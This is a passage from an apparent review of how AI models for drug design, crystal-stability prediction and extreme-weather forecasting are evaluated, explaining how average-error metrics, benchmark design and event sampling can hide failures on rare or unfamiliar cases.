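The exception is IsoDDE, a drug design system from Isomorphic Labs, the Google DeepMind spin-off that helped develop AlphaFold 3. Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced in February that IsoDDE had more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the least similar group of Runs N' Poses. The trade article *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine* gives the technical report's figures as 50% for IsoDDE and 23.3% for AlphaFold 3. On FoldBench, IsoDDE placed 76% of ligands correctly, compared with 64.9% for AlphaFold 3.

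If these figures hold up, this is the largest advance so far on unfamiliar molecules, and an average would barely have shown it. But IsoDDE still fails on half of the least familiar complexes, about twice its failure rate on FoldBench. Its 50% success rate isn't directly comparable with the 28.9% that Jang and colleagues measured for AlphaFold 3, because they used a slightly different selection of ligands.

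Isomorphic Labs made these measurements itself and hasn't released the system or explained how it works. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’*, Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University who is building open versions of AlphaFold, called the system a major advance and was especially impressed by its results on unfamiliar molecules. Diego del Alamo of Takeda Pharmaceuticals pointed out that Isomorphic had been seeking access to drug firms' private structures, so outsiders can't tell how much any extra data contributed to the results. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubts that private data were essential, because the Boltz team is seeing gains with public data.

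The meaning of the 50% depends on IsoDDE's training data. Runs N' Poses measures similarity against public structures, so a complex in its hardest group could still resemble the training data of a model trained on private ones. Isomorphic Labs says it has other versions of IsoDDE, including some for its partners, that use different data sources from the version in the report. To find out whether IsoDDE generalises better or was simply trained on more similar structures, someone would have to calculate each test complex's similarity to everything in the model's training data, as Škrinjar and colleagues did for Boltz-2.

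## Materials models: low average error and wrong discoveries

Co-folding models tend to fail on unfamiliar molecules. A materials model can also fail on familiar materials, because a search for new crystals turns its predictions into yes-or-no decisions about which candidates are stable enough to be worth making. A model with a small average error can still label thousands of unstable crystals as stable.

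### How a crystal counts as stable

A crystal is stable if its atoms can't reach a lower energy by forming other compounds. Researchers usually estimate these energies with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical calculation that takes a lot of computing time. They train AI models to predict the DFT results. The usual measure is the formation energy, the crystal's energy per atom compared with that of the pure elements, in electronvolts (eV).

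Suppose elements A and B form one known compound, AB, with a formation energy of −1.0 eV per atom. A candidate crystal, A₃B, has a formation energy of −0.45 eV per atom, well below that of the pure elements, which is 0. But the same atoms could instead form AB and leftover A, with half of the atoms in each, for an average of −0.5. The candidate is 0.05 eV per atom above that average, so it should break down into AB and A.

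The convex hull is the lowest energy that known compounds, or mixtures of them, can reach at each composition. A candidate on or below the hull counts as stable. In *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions*, Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2025) caution that the hull describes materials at absolute zero, so it leaves out the effects of heat and disorder. Some crystals that pass this test will be impossible to make. The researchers still prefer the hull to formation energy alone, which doesn't show whether a competing compound has a lower energy.

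### Small errors near a boundary

An error of 0.03 eV per atom is small compared with a formation energy of −1.0, but it can change whether a candidate 0.02 eV from the hull is classified as stable. Suppose a search covers 150 stable and 850 unstable candidates. Fifty of the stable ones and 150 of the unstable ones are within 0.03 eV of the hull. Each of three models mispredicts every energy by exactly 0.03 eV, but the errors are in different directions.

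| Invented example | Labelled stable | Wrongly labelled stable | Precision | Stable crystals missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.03 eV too low | 300 | 150 | 50% | 0 |
| Too low half the time, too high half the time | 200 | 75 | 62.5% | 25 |
| Always 0.03 eV too high | 100 | 0 | 100% | 50 |

Precision is the share of crystals labelled stable that really are. All three models have a mean error of 0.03 eV, yet their precision ranges from 50% to 100%. Precision also depends on how many candidates lie close to the hull. If only 10 stable and 30 unstable candidates were that close, the second model would have a precision of 91%.

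The search also favours errors in one direction. The second model's errors average zero over all 1,000 candidates, but half of the 200 it labels stable are near the hull, and it labels those stable because it predicts too low an energy for each one. A chemist who works through the list will therefore find the crystals less stable, on average, than the model predicted.

### What Matbench Discovery found

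Riebesell and colleagues built Matbench Discovery, a public benchmark, to test models on this decision. The models train on up to about 154,000 crystals from the Materials Project, a database of DFT calculations. The test set has 215,000 crystals, made by swapping elements in known crystals, as a real search might do. Of these, 33,000 are stable.

Each model starts from the unrelaxed crystal, before DFT has moved the atoms to their lowest-energy positions. Starting from the relaxed crystal would require the slow DFT calculation that the model is supposed to avoid. Most of the best models are universal interatomic potentials, which predict the forces on the atoms and use them to relax the crystal themselves.

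| Model | Mean error, eV per atom | Precision | Share of stable crystals found |
|---|---|---|---|
| eSEN-30M-MP | 0.033 | 80.4% | 86.1% |
| CHGNet | 0.063 | 51.4% | 75.8% |
| CGCNN+P | 0.113 | 39.2% | 69.3% |
| CGCNN | 0.138 | 43.6% | 60.5% |
| No-skill baseline | 0.124 | 15.4% | 23.2% |

The best model, eSEN-30M-MP, labelled about 35,000 crystals stable, but nearly 7,000 of them were unstable. It mislabelled only 3.8% of the unstable crystals, but unstable crystals outnumber stable ones by more than five to one.

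The mean error can even rank models in the wrong order. CGCNN+P has a lower mean error than CGCNN, but a larger share of its discoveries are false. Riebesell and colleagues trace this to its predictions, which crowd more closely around the hull, so smaller errors are enough to flip a label. The baseline gets its mean error by predicting the same average value for every crystal, and it beats CGCNN on that measure although it can't pick out a single stable one. (Its precision comes from random labels.)

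Two models with the same mean error can also differ in how many false discoveries they make. Matbench Discovery's *Crystal Stability Prediction Metrics* lists a mean error of 0.028 eV for both ORB v2 and MACE-MPA-0. They find almost the same share of stable crystals, but MACE-MPA-0 wrongly classifies 2.7% of the unstable ones as stable, compared with 1.3% for ORB v2.

Every model in the main comparison labelled too many crystals as stable, by 133% in the worst case. Riebesell and colleagues suspect this is because stable materials are unusually common in the training data, so the models learn to expect low energies. They consider a false discovery worse than a missed one because it wastes laboratory time. With most weather warnings, by contrast, a miss does more harm than a false alarm.

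The problem is much smaller for a laboratory that tests only a model's top-ranked candidates. Of the 10,000 crystals that EquiformerV2 + DeNS ranked as most stable, about 97% were stable, compared with 77% of all the crystals it labelled stable. CHGNet did better than several higher-scoring models on its top-ranked candidates. The right model therefore depends partly on how many candidates a laboratory can test.

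### The leaderboard in 2026

By 25 November 2026, the Matbench Discovery leaderboard ranked models by a combined score. Half of it is F1, a balance between precision and the share of stable crystals found:

F1 = 2 × precision × share found / (precision + share found)

Another 40% comes from how well a model predicts heat conduction, which depends on how atoms vibrate, and 10% from how closely its relaxed crystals match those from DFT.

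| Rank and model | Combined score | F1 | Precision | Mean error, eV per atom | Heat-conduction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT | 0.913 | 0.935 | 93.1% | 0.017 | 0.081 |
| 2. Prophet-OAME-MBD | 0.912 | 0.928 | 92.7% | 0.018 | 0.065 |
| 3. DPA-4.1-Max-OAM | 0.910 | 0.933 | 94.2% | 0.017 | 0.090 |
| 8. PET-OAM-XL | 0.898 | 0.924 | 92.9% | 0.019 | 0.119 |
| 20. DPA-4.0.1-Pro-MPtrj | 0.840 | 0.857 | 85.7% | 0.029 | 0.211 |
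| 42. eqV2 M | 0.558 | 0.917 | 92.4% | 0.020 | 1.771 |

False discoveries have become much rarer. The leading model has a precision of 93.1%, so about 7% of the crystals it labels stable are not, and the total it labels stable is close to the true number. The leading model trained on far more data than the original rules allowed. DPA-4.0.1-Pro-MPtrj, the highest-ranked model that used only the original training data, has a mean error of 0.029 eV, and one in seven of its discoveries is false.

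The combined score can hide the quality a particular user needs. eqV2 M ranks 13th by F1 but 42nd overall, because its heat-conduction error is among the worst on the board. For someone who only wants a list of stable crystals, it is much better than its overall rank suggests. That person might also prefer the third-placed model to the first. The two are closely related, but the first-placed model had extra training on atomic vibrations, which lowered its heat-conduction error but slightly reduced its precision.

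Models don't stay in first place for long either. In February, the Swiss university EPFL announced in a news release, *A New Reference Model for Machine-Learning–Driven Materials Discovery* (2026), that PET-OAM-XL had reached the top. By late November it was eighth, only 0.015 behind the leader.

Riebesell and colleagues warn developers against tuning a model purely for this benchmark, since emphasizing energies more heavily can raise its score but make its force predictions less accurate. The leaderboard also tests models on long simulations and pairs of atoms, but these results don't count towards the combined score.

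### Forces that are too weak

Engineers use interatomic potentials for more than finding stable crystals, such as studying how ions move through a battery or how a metal behaves around a missing atom. In these cases the atoms are far from their resting positions, and the models' training data contain few such arrangements.

Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, tested the universal potentials M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0. The force on an atom is how steeply the crystal's energy changes as the atom moves. The training data came mostly from DFT relaxations, in which atoms stay near their resting positions, where the energy is lowest and forces are small. Further from those positions, the models predicted forces that were too small, an error that Deng and colleagues call softening.

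It appeared in every task they tried:

- **Surfaces:** The models underestimated the energy needed to create almost all of 147 surfaces.
- **Defects:** They mostly underestimated the energy of about 130 defects, such as missing or misplaced atoms.
- **Mixtures:** They underestimated the energy cost of mixing calcium oxide with magnesium oxide, which would make the two seem to mix at too low a temperature.
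- **Vibrations:** For more than 90% of 229 compounds, the highest vibration frequency was too low.
- **Moving ions:** Across 470 paths for magnesium ions, the energy barriers were mostly too low, with mean errors of 0.30 to 0.49 eV.

The barrier errors matter most in practice, because the rate at which ions hop depends exponentially on the barrier. At room temperature, a barrier predicted 0.3 eV too low makes the predicted hopping rate about 100,000 times too high. A search for battery materials that conduct ions quickly could therefore select many that conduct them slowly.

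Deng and colleagues tested how widespread softening is by simulating 1,000 compounds at 1,000 kelvin, taking ten snapshots of each, and plotting the predicted forces against those from DFT. The best-fitting line would have a slope of 1 if the forces were right on average. For more than 90% of the compounds, the slope was below 1 for all three models.

This resembles the way weather models flatten storms, but it happens because the materials models had too few examples of steep slopes. Uncertainty isn't the cause, since the positions of the atoms fix the DFT energy exactly and leave no range of outcomes to average.

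Because much of the error is a uniform weakness, a very simple correction helps. It multiplies every predicted energy by the same number, c:

corrected energy = c × predicted energy

Force is the gradient of the energy, so this also multiplies the forces by c. For a compound of lithium, boron, phosphorus and oxygen, CHGNet's forces had a slope of 0.859, so c should be about 1.16. In principle, one force value from DFT is enough to estimate c. Deng and colleagues estimated it from one high-energy arrangement of the atoms, and the correction raised the slope to 0.965 and cut the mean force error from 0.190 to 0.166 eV per ångström.

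Even a perfect choice of c would have left an error of 0.162, so softening accounted for only a small part of the total. Retraining the whole model on ten structures lowered the error to 0.125. Both tests used the same compound for correction and scoring. They are good evidence that a battery researcher can adapt a model to one material with very few calculations, but they don't show that the correction would work for another material.

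*Fine-Tuning Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* reaches a similar conclusion from other cases.

In this 2025 tutorial, fine-tuning substantially improved accuracy on cases that included solid electrolytes, stacking faults in metals, and boundaries between solids and liquids.

Structures for fine-tuning often come from a simulation run with the universal model itself, so softening can affect which atomic arrangements enter the new training data. *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares this shortcut with a slower procedure for liquids, which retrains the model after each round of simulation and uses the improved version to generate the next batch of structures.

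Newer potentials seem to show less softening near the atoms' resting positions. Heat conduction depends on the curvature of the energy landscape there, and the three models that Deng and colleagues tested have heat-conduction errors between 0.68 and 1.72 on the leaderboard, compared with less than 0.1 for the current top three. These errors are weaker evidence about surfaces or ion barriers, which involve larger departures from the resting positions. Deng and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's GNoME potential still showed some softening after training on 89 million structures.

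### Tests against real minerals

A model that imitated DFT perfectly would still repeat DFT's errors, so Mannan, Bihani and colleagues (2025), in *UniFFBench*, compared models with laboratory measurements of about 1,500 minerals. They simulated each mineral for 50 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) after a settling period, using the temperature and pressure of the measurement where these were known. A simulation counted as a failure if it broke down or its result was wrong by more than 100%.

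ORB and MatterSim completed every simulation, while CHGNet and M3GNet failed on more than 85% of them. MACE and SevenNet completed about 95% of simulations under extreme temperatures and pressures, but only about 75% for minerals in which different atoms share the same sites at random. Small energy and force errors at the start of a run were a poor predictor of whether it would later fail.

Even among the models that kept running, none had an average density error within the 2–3% that practical work requires. UMA, which was trained on about 500 million structures, had a mean density error of 5.3%. These averages leave out failed simulations, much as hurricane scores leave out storms that a model loses track of, so they overstate accuracy most for the models whose simulations fail most often.

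Errors in DFT explain only part of the gap. Mannan and colleagues also had DFT results for ten of the minerals. The average density error was 2.5% for DFT and 5.2% for the AI models. For the stiffness of calcite under shear (a sideways push), the error was 2.0% for DFT and 188.6% for the AI models. Ten minerals are a small sample, but differences this large are hard to dismiss.

Stiffness is hard to predict because it depends on how quickly forces change as atoms move, which is the curvature of the energy landscape. Suppose a model's energy curve matches the true one except for a small ripple, a × sin(x/b), where x is an atom's position. The energy error is never more than a, but the force error can reach a/b and the curvature error a/b². If a is 0.001 eV and b is 0.02 ångströms, the energy is wrong by at most 0.001 eV, but the force can be wrong by up to 0.05 eV per ångström and the curvature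 by up to 2.5 eV per square ångström. If the true curvature is 5 eV per square ångström, the curvature error can be as large as 50%.

ORB is the clearest example of why a model shouldn't be judged by one strength. It completed every simulation and was among the better models on density, but its errors on individual measures of stiffness were consistently above 80%. Mannan and colleagues point out that ORB predicts forces directly instead of deriving them from an energy, so its forces need not be consistent with any energy function. More data didn't solve the problem for UMA, whose predictions of stiffness under stretching were off by 79% on average.

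They also found little correlation between the models' accuracy on formation energies in Matbench Discovery and their accuracy on measured density, crystal dimensions and stiffness. The comparison covers only a handful of models and tests them only on minerals, so it is weak evidence about alloys or glasses. The leaderboard's heat-conduction test now penalises some of the same faults, since ORB v2 and eqV2 M, which predict forces directly, do very badly on it.

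### Heat, pressure and chemical reactions

*MLIP Arena* (2025) describes tests that check whether a model's predictions follow basic physics, rather than whether they match DFT energies. For example, two atoms pushed very close together must repel each other. Atoms often come close in hot or compressed materials, and if a model predicts attraction there, they can collapse into each other and ruin the simulation.

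One test heats random mixtures of materials from 300 to 3,000 kelvin, and another also raises the pressure to 500 gigapascals, about five million times atmospheric pressure. ORB v2, which has no built-in short-range repulsion, was the fastest model, but it and many earlier models couldn't sustain the highest pressures.

A simpler test moves two identical atoms apart in empty space. For a typical pair, the force changes direction once, from pushing apart to pulling together. In eSEN's predictions, it changed direction four times on average, although eSEN was the best model for crystal stability in the comparison by Riebesell and colleagues. MACE-MPA averaged 1.4 changes. *MLIP Arena* suggests that errors in the forces between pairs partly cancel inside a crystal, where each atom has many neighbours. The poor result therefore doesn't make eSEN a bad tool for crystals, but it does make it risky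 for gases or reactions, where the errors are less likely to cancel.

Simulating burning hydrogen directly tests how well models handle chemical reactions. The simulation heats hydrogen and oxygen to 3,000 kelvin and cools them again over a nanosecond, which takes two million steps. Bonds break and form throughout, and the training data contain few examples of this. How well the models reproduced the reaction did not correlate with their accuracy on crystals.

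Good performance on ordinary crystals also did not carry over to sheets only a few atoms thick. The best model at identifying which of these sheets were stable against small vibrations had an F1 score of only 0.42, averaged over the classes.

### When a new element isn't unfamiliar

Developers often test how a model handles distribution shift by leaving a whole group of materials out of training, such as every compound that contains magnesium. If the model still does well, they may conclude that it can handle new chemistry. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran more than 700 such tests on three databases and found that most were easy.

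The accuracy measure was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model no better than always predicting the average, and negative for a worse one. ALIGNN, a neural network, scored above 0.95 for 85% of the elements left out of the Materials Project data, and a much simpler model built from decision trees did so for 68%. Crystals with a left-out type of symmetry were even easier to predict, because a slight distortion can change a crystal's symmetry while hardly moving its atoms.

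The models succeed because they receive each element's chemical properties, such as its position in the periodic table. A model that has never seen magnesium can still learn from similar elements. To check this, Li and colleagues mapped the materials using the model's internal representations and looked at whether each test material fell in a region with many training examples. About 76% of the magnesium compounds did, compared with only 13% of the oxygen compounds. On the remaining oxygen compounds, the model's R² was close to 0.

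In protein benchmarks, filters meant to remove familiar cases let near-copies through. The test materials here do contain something new, but it makes little difference to the model. In both fields, a developer can mistake interpolation (filling gaps between known examples) for an ability to handle unfamiliar cases.

Google DeepMind trained its GNoME models on crystals with up to four elements and presented their success on crystals with five or more as an ability that emerged with scale. Li and colleagues disputed this, finding that 92% of such crystals lay within the region covered by the training data. The error on them was lower than on an ordinary test set, and it fell steadily with more data rather than suddenly.

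The hard cases were mainly compounds of hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, and more training data often didn't help with them. When Li and colleagues expanded a training set of structures without hydrogen from 10,000 to a million, the error on hydrogen compounds rose fivefold. Accuracy on fluorine compounds also fell as the training set grew. The models had apparently become more specialised in the chemistry they were trained on.

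More data can still help materials models. None of the added structures contained the missing element, and a developer who cared about fluorides would add fluorides. Riebesell and colleagues argue that artificial splits of this kind can test situations nobody will face, and they prefer to test models on the output of a realistic search. They also expect larger training sets to keep lowering errors, and leaderboard results have so far supported this. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because more data of the same kind improves results on materials the data already cover, but a model needs examples of unfamiliar chemistry to predict it well.

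The models did not always fail completely on the hard elements. ALIGNN predicted energies that were too high for oxygen compounds, but its predictions still had a correlation of 0.9 with the DFT values. It could therefore rank the compounds fairly well, and a simple correction would remove much of the error. However, a good ranking is not enough to label a compound as stable or unstable, because the label depends on the energy value itself.

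### Searching for exceptional materials

Most searches are for a material that is stable and also harder, stiffer or better at conducting heat than any known material, so the property values of interest lie beyond the training range. *Known Unknowns* (Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2025) tested prediction in that range by withholding from training the 5% of materials with the highest values of each property.

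The standard models predicted ordinary materials well, but in the examples that Segal and colleagues plotted, they never predicted a value above the highest one in their training data. Segal and colleagues' alternative model predicts the difference between two materials instead of a value for one. For example, it learns from its training data how stiffness changes between BiDyPd (bismuth, dysprosium and palladium) and B₄ReTh (boron, rhenium and thorium). It can then start from BiHoPd and apply a similar change to predict the stiffness of B₄ReU. Each new compound has one element of its counterpart replaced by a neighbouring one, and the predicted stiffness can be higher than any in the training data.

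The next table gives results for bulk modulus, a measure of resistance to compression, in the Materials Project data. The error covers only the withheld materials. Precision is the share of a model's top picks that were among the stiffest materials, adjusted for how rare such materials are in practice. Random picks would have a precision of about 3%.

| Model | Mean error on the stiffest 5%, gigapascals | Precision of top picks |
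|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression, a simple linear method | 151 | 22% |
| MODNet | 60.1 | 21% |
| CrabNet | 57.8 | 14% |
| Method based on differences | 45.8 | 60% |

CrabNet's error was less than half that of ridge regression, yet it was worse at finding the stiffest materials. Average error can therefore favour the wrong model for a search, even when it is calculated only over the extremes. A model that predicts nearly the same value for all high-value materials, just below the maximum it can predict, may have moderate errors but rank the best candidates poorly.

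The new method's gains were uneven. It raised precision from 0% to 67% for steel strength, but that dataset has only 312 entries, so the withheld 5% contains about 16 steels. For shear stiffness in another database, it scored 7%, the same as ridge regression and MODNet. For thermal conductivity, ridge regression found more of the best materials than the new method did.

*Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning* (2026) uses a neural network to describe each structure and a separate, simpler model to predict the property. Trained on formation energies between −1.7 and 0.1 eV per atom, the combined model predicted values well outside that range with an R² of 0.975, while the predictions of CGCNN, a standard network, stayed close to the training range. Formation energy is relatively easy to extrapolate, though, because much of it depends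 on which elements a material contains. The strength of a steel also depends on its processing, which a chemical formula doesn't include.

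## Tests designed around rare, high-stakes cases

Most of the failures described so far were found by scoring the rare cases separately. In weather forecasting, researchers mostly did this in one-off studies, each with its own definition of an extreme. In 2026 several teams published benchmarks that anyone can run on a new model. The order of the steps in such a test matters because a choice made after seeing the forecasts can unintentionally favour one model.

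### Start from the harm

An evaluator first has to decide which event does the damage and which quantity measures it. *Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) chooses its measures by impact. For a heatwave, it scores the highest temperature and the warmest night, because more people die when they can't cool down overnight. For a tropical cyclone, it scores where and when the storm makes landfall and how strong it is then, and it leaves out storms that stay at sea.

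For the Pacific Northwest heatwave of June 2021, the result depended on which temperature was scored. AIFS forecast the highest temperature better than HRES at all lead times, but no AI model beat HRES on the warmest night. An evaluator who scored only the daytime peak would have missed this weakness, which matters for health.

Sometimes a model doesn't forecast the harmful quantity. Pasche, Wider and colleagues (2024) studied the humid heatwave that struck South Asia in April 2023 in *Validating Deep-Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events*. The danger to health depended on both temperature and humidity, but GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet didn't predict humidity at the surface. For the first two, the team substituted humidity at a nearby pressure level, and both models underestimated the danger over Bangladesh by more than HRES did. FourCastNet had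 no suitable substitute. A benchmark limited to variables that every model predicts would have missed this problem. WeatherNext 3 now forecasts dewpoint, a measure of humidity, near the ground.

### Fix the list before looking at the forecasts

Extreme Weather Bench covers five hazards, with cases from 2020 to 2024.

| Hazard | Cases | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Heatwaves | 46 | Highest temperature, warmest night, days of warning |
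| Major freezes | 14 | Temperature errors, days of warning |
| Severe thunderstorm outbreaks | 115 | Overlap of forecast and observed risk areas, false alarms, storm reports caught |
| Atmospheric rivers (long bands of very moist air) | 56 | Place of landfall, overlap of areas, days of warning |
| Tropical cyclones | 98 | Place and time of landfall, wind and pressure there |

The counts add up to 329, although the documentation, ExtremeWeatherBench's *Case Studies*, gives the total as 337.

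McGovern and colleagues collected candidate events from disaster databases, news reports and the research literature, then applied fixed rules to them. A heatwave had to have temperatures above the 85th percentile for the place and time of year for at least three days in a row. To set its boundaries, they drew a box around the centre and moved each edge outwards one degree at a time until fewer than half the points on that edge met the rule.

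Choosing events by the harm they did can still bias the comparison. Pasche and colleagues point out that some disasters may have been so damaging because the official forecast was poor. Those forecasts came largely from physics-based models, so a list of famous disasters could make HRES look worse than it usually is.

*ExtremePhysBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) selects its events from the 2022–2025 weather records entirely by rule, without consulting any model's forecasts. It contains 820 events: 314 of extreme heat, 106 of extreme cold, 275 of heavy rain and 125 cyclones that reached land. It also fixes the time at which to score each event, so nobody can pick an hour that favors a model. For heat, cold and rain, that time is midnight Greenwich time on the second day. With several lead times per event, the list yields 6,317 forecasting tasks. The benchmark records missing values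 as invalid output, so a model can't drop a hard task by returning them.

Wang and colleagues have 314 heat events from four years, compared with 46 from five years in Extreme Weather Bench. The longer list includes milder events, and many of the 314 probably did little damage.

The evaluator should also choose the observations at this stage. McGovern and colleagues use station readings and storm reports where they can, and ERA5 where they can't. *RealBench* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared ERA5 with more than 10,000 weather stations in 2025 and found a typical gap of 2.1 degrees in temperature near the ground. That is larger than the AI models' 1.4-degree error on heat records when scored against ERA5, although part of the gap comes from comparing a station at a single point with a grid cell.

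### Count misses and false alarms

A heatwave lasts for days, so an evaluator needs a rule for when a forecast has caught it. RealBench matches forecast and observed heatwaves by their overlap in time:

overlap = days in both ÷ days in either

Suppose a heatwave lasts from 10 to 15 July and the forecast put it from 12 to 17 July. Four days fall in both periods and eight fall in at least one, so the overlap is 4/8, or 0.5. The forecast counts as a hit if the threshold is 0.4, but as both a miss and a false alarm if the threshold is 0.6. An evaluator who sets the threshold after seeing the results can therefore change how the models rank.

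A forecast can miss an extreme event and still score well on measures that don't use a threshold. *Evaluating the Predictability of Selected Weather Extremes with Aurora* (2026) tested Aurora on 16 well-known events, including the 2018 European cold spell called the Beast from the East. Two weeks ahead, Aurora's temperature map had a correlation of 0.875 with the real one. But it showed only 10.6% of the region below freezing, when the true figure was 68.5%. No model can be expected to get such a freeze right two weeks ahead, but a reader who saw only the correlation would think Aurora had come close.

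Cyclone tests need a rule for scoring forecasts that go badly wrong. Typhoon Hinnamnor turned north-east towards South Korea in September 2022, but Aurora's forecasts sent it west towards southern China. Three days ahead, the forecast landfall was 1,690 kilometres from the real one. Extreme Weather Bench counts a forecast storm only if it is within five degrees (about 550 kilometres) of the observed track, and a forecast landfall only if it is within 24 hours of the real one. A failure like this would probably leave no valid landfall to score, so it would be left out of the average error unless the evaluator also counted misses. RealBench has a similar gap because it averages cyclone errors only over the storms that every model tracked.

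To avoid the forecaster's dilemma, a test also needs cases in which the disaster didn't happen. McGovern and colleagues call these "marginal" cases. For thunderstorms in North America, these are days with no tornado reports and fewer than ten hail reports. The AI models predicted too much severe weather on those days, even though they had generally beaten HRES on outbreaks in both the overlap of risk areas and the share of false alarms.

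The marginal cases for heat and cold are less demanding because they are ordinary weather, spells of at least five days in which temperatures stayed between the 16th and 84th percentiles. All the AI models beat HRES on them, as their average scores would suggest. A harder test would pair each heatwave with a period in the same place and season when high pressure built up in a similar way but didn't lead to extreme heat. Extreme Weather Bench has no marginal cases for cyclones or atmospheric rivers.

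Matched cases also distort the share of warnings that are false. Suppose a test has 30 disasters and 30 near misses, and a model gives warnings for 27 of the disasters and 3 of the near misses. In the test, 10% of its warnings are false. But if near misses are 20 times as common as disasters in real life, 30 disasters come with 600 near misses, and the model gives 60 false warnings along with 27 correct ones. Then 69% of its warnings are false. The evaluator has to scale the result to the real frequencies before saying how far to trust a warning.

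### Report each group apart

No single model did best across all the first results from Extreme Weather Bench. In the Americas, the AI models mostly forecast cyclones' central pressure at landfall better than HRES. In the eastern hemisphere, their errors in wind speed at landfall were consistently larger. The AI models predicted where atmospheric rivers would make landfall better than HRES in North America but not in Europe or Australia, where there were fewer cases. In the freezes, every model had trouble predicting the lowest temperatures at long lead times.

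If the groups differ in more than one respect, the comparison can mislead. The Aurora study compared floods from the years in the model's training data with later floods. One day ahead, the correlation between forecast and observed rain was 0.54–0.56 for the earlier floods and 0.03–0.39 for the later ones. The gap could mean that the model does well only on familiar cases, but it could also reflect the types of storm involved. The earlier floods came from large monsoon systems, while the later ones included small thunderstorm systems that are hard for every global model to forecast. The study acknowledges that it can't separate the two explanations. Doing so would require monsoon floods from after the training period and thunderstorm floods from within it.

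The gap is much smaller for the temperature events. The study also mistakenly lists the Texas freeze of February 2021 under the training years, even though it gives 2020 as the last training year.

### Similar errors, different storms

ExtremePhysBench tests whether a forecast has the right physical structure as well as the right values. Its 25 diagnostics combine several variables, as a meteorologist would when explaining a storm. For heavy rain, one measures how strongly the winds bring moisture together. For a cyclone, another measures how much warmer the core is than its surroundings. Ten of the diagnostics apply to every hazard, five to heat and cold, five to rain and five to cyclones.

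Wang and colleagues compute each diagnostic from the forecast and from ERA5, and turn the difference E into a score:

score = 100 × exp(−(E/S)²)

S is a fixed scale for that diagnostic. A perfect match scores 100, an error of half S scores 78, and an error equal to S scores 37.

The leading example is Cyclone Meari. The RMSEs of Pangu-Weather's and GraphCast's forecasts differed by at most 10% on each of 15 ordinary measures, which covered pressure-level height, temperature, humidity and wind at three levels. Yet Pangu-Weather's physical score was 38.8, while GraphCast's was 29.3.

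The gap between 38.8 and 29.3 is less dramatic than it sounds, because on a single diagnostic an error only about 14% larger would produce it. The two scores are averages over many diagnostics, so some underlying differences must be bigger than that and others smaller. Wang and colleagues searched for pairs of forecasts with this contrast, and they say the examples don't show how common it is. Across the seven systems they tested, rankings by physical score and by RMSE mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.89. The agreement was weakest for cyclones, at 0.70.

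ExtremePhysBench's overall score can hide as much as a win rate. FengWu, a Chinese AI model, comes first with 46.0, ahead of Aurora with 42.6. But Aurora leads on cyclones, 62.1 to 57.8, and FengWu scores lowest of the six AI models on the winds circling the storm's centre, with 69.7 against Aurora's 87.2. The overall score leaves out the diagnostics specific to each hazard, including those winds, so it is unsuitable for choosing a model for typhoon warnings.

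The choice of reference data also affects cyclone scores, because ERA5 blurs the centres of cyclones. When Wang and colleagues rescored the American physics-based model against its own starting states, its cyclone score rose by 8.6 points, but its overall score was still below those of the AI models.

### How much thirty events can tell

If a model fails on a share p of events, the chance that it gets through n independent events without a failure is:

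(1 − p)ⁿ

With a failure rate of 10%, the chance of no failures in 30 events is 0.9³⁰, or 4%. Seeing no failures in 30 events therefore only just rules out a 10% failure rate at the usual 95% confidence level. The exact upper limit on the failure rate is 9.5%, and dividing 3 by the number of events gives a good approximation.

Extreme Weather Bench aims for at least 30 cases per hazard. A model that handled all of the benchmark's 14 freezes could still fail on up to 19% of freezes in general. The limit would be 6% for the 46 heatwaves and 3% for the 98 cyclones. An evaluator would need about 300 events with no failures to show that a model fails less than once in a hundred.

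Comparisons between models have the same problem. If two models are equally good, one or the other will still have the smaller error in at least 20 of 30 events about one time in ten, so a 20-to-10 split is not clear evidence that one is better.

Grid cells make a sample look much larger than it is. The 162,751 heat records that Zhang and colleagues counted in 2020 are not 162,751 separate tests, since one heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring cells for several days. If a model misjudges the high pressure, it will be wrong in all of them. When N cells come from heatwaves of m cells each, and the errors of two cells in the same heatwave have a correlation of r, the sample is worth roughly this many independent cells:

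N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If cells within a heatwave have a correlation of 0.5, five heatwaves of 1,000 cells each provide about as much information as ten independent cells. Protein tests have the same problem. The 171 structures of one coronavirus enzyme in Runs N' Poses are closer to one test repeated with variations than to 171 separate tests.

The remedy is to resample whole events:

1. Put everything that belongs to one event into a single block, including all its grid cells, start times and lead times.
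2. Draw as many events as the list contains, at random and with replacement, so that some come up twice and others not at all.
3. Calculate the difference between the two models on the drawn events, using the same events for both.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Suppose an AI model's average error is lower than its rival's by 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 degrees in four heatwaves, but higher by 1.2 degrees in a fifth heatwave. Each heatwave covers 1,000 grid cells, so the model's average advantage is 0.12 degrees. If individual cells vary by about a degree around their heatwave's average, resampling the cells gives a range of 0.09 to 0.15 degrees, so the win looks certain. Resampling the heatwaves instead gives a range from 0.52 degrees better to 0.56 degrees worse, and even that is probably too narrow with so few events.

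Wang and colleagues resample by event, so they base their uncertainty ranges on 820 events rather than 6,317 tasks. Aurora's overall score is 3.4 points below FengWu's, with a range of 2.9 to 3.9. For cyclones alone, Aurora is 4.3 points ahead, with a range of 1.9 to 6.9. They don't adjust these ranges for the number of comparisons. Some events may also belong to the same weather pattern, such as when one zone of high pressure brings heat to separate regions. Resampling would then treat those events as more independent than they are.

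### What one disaster can establish

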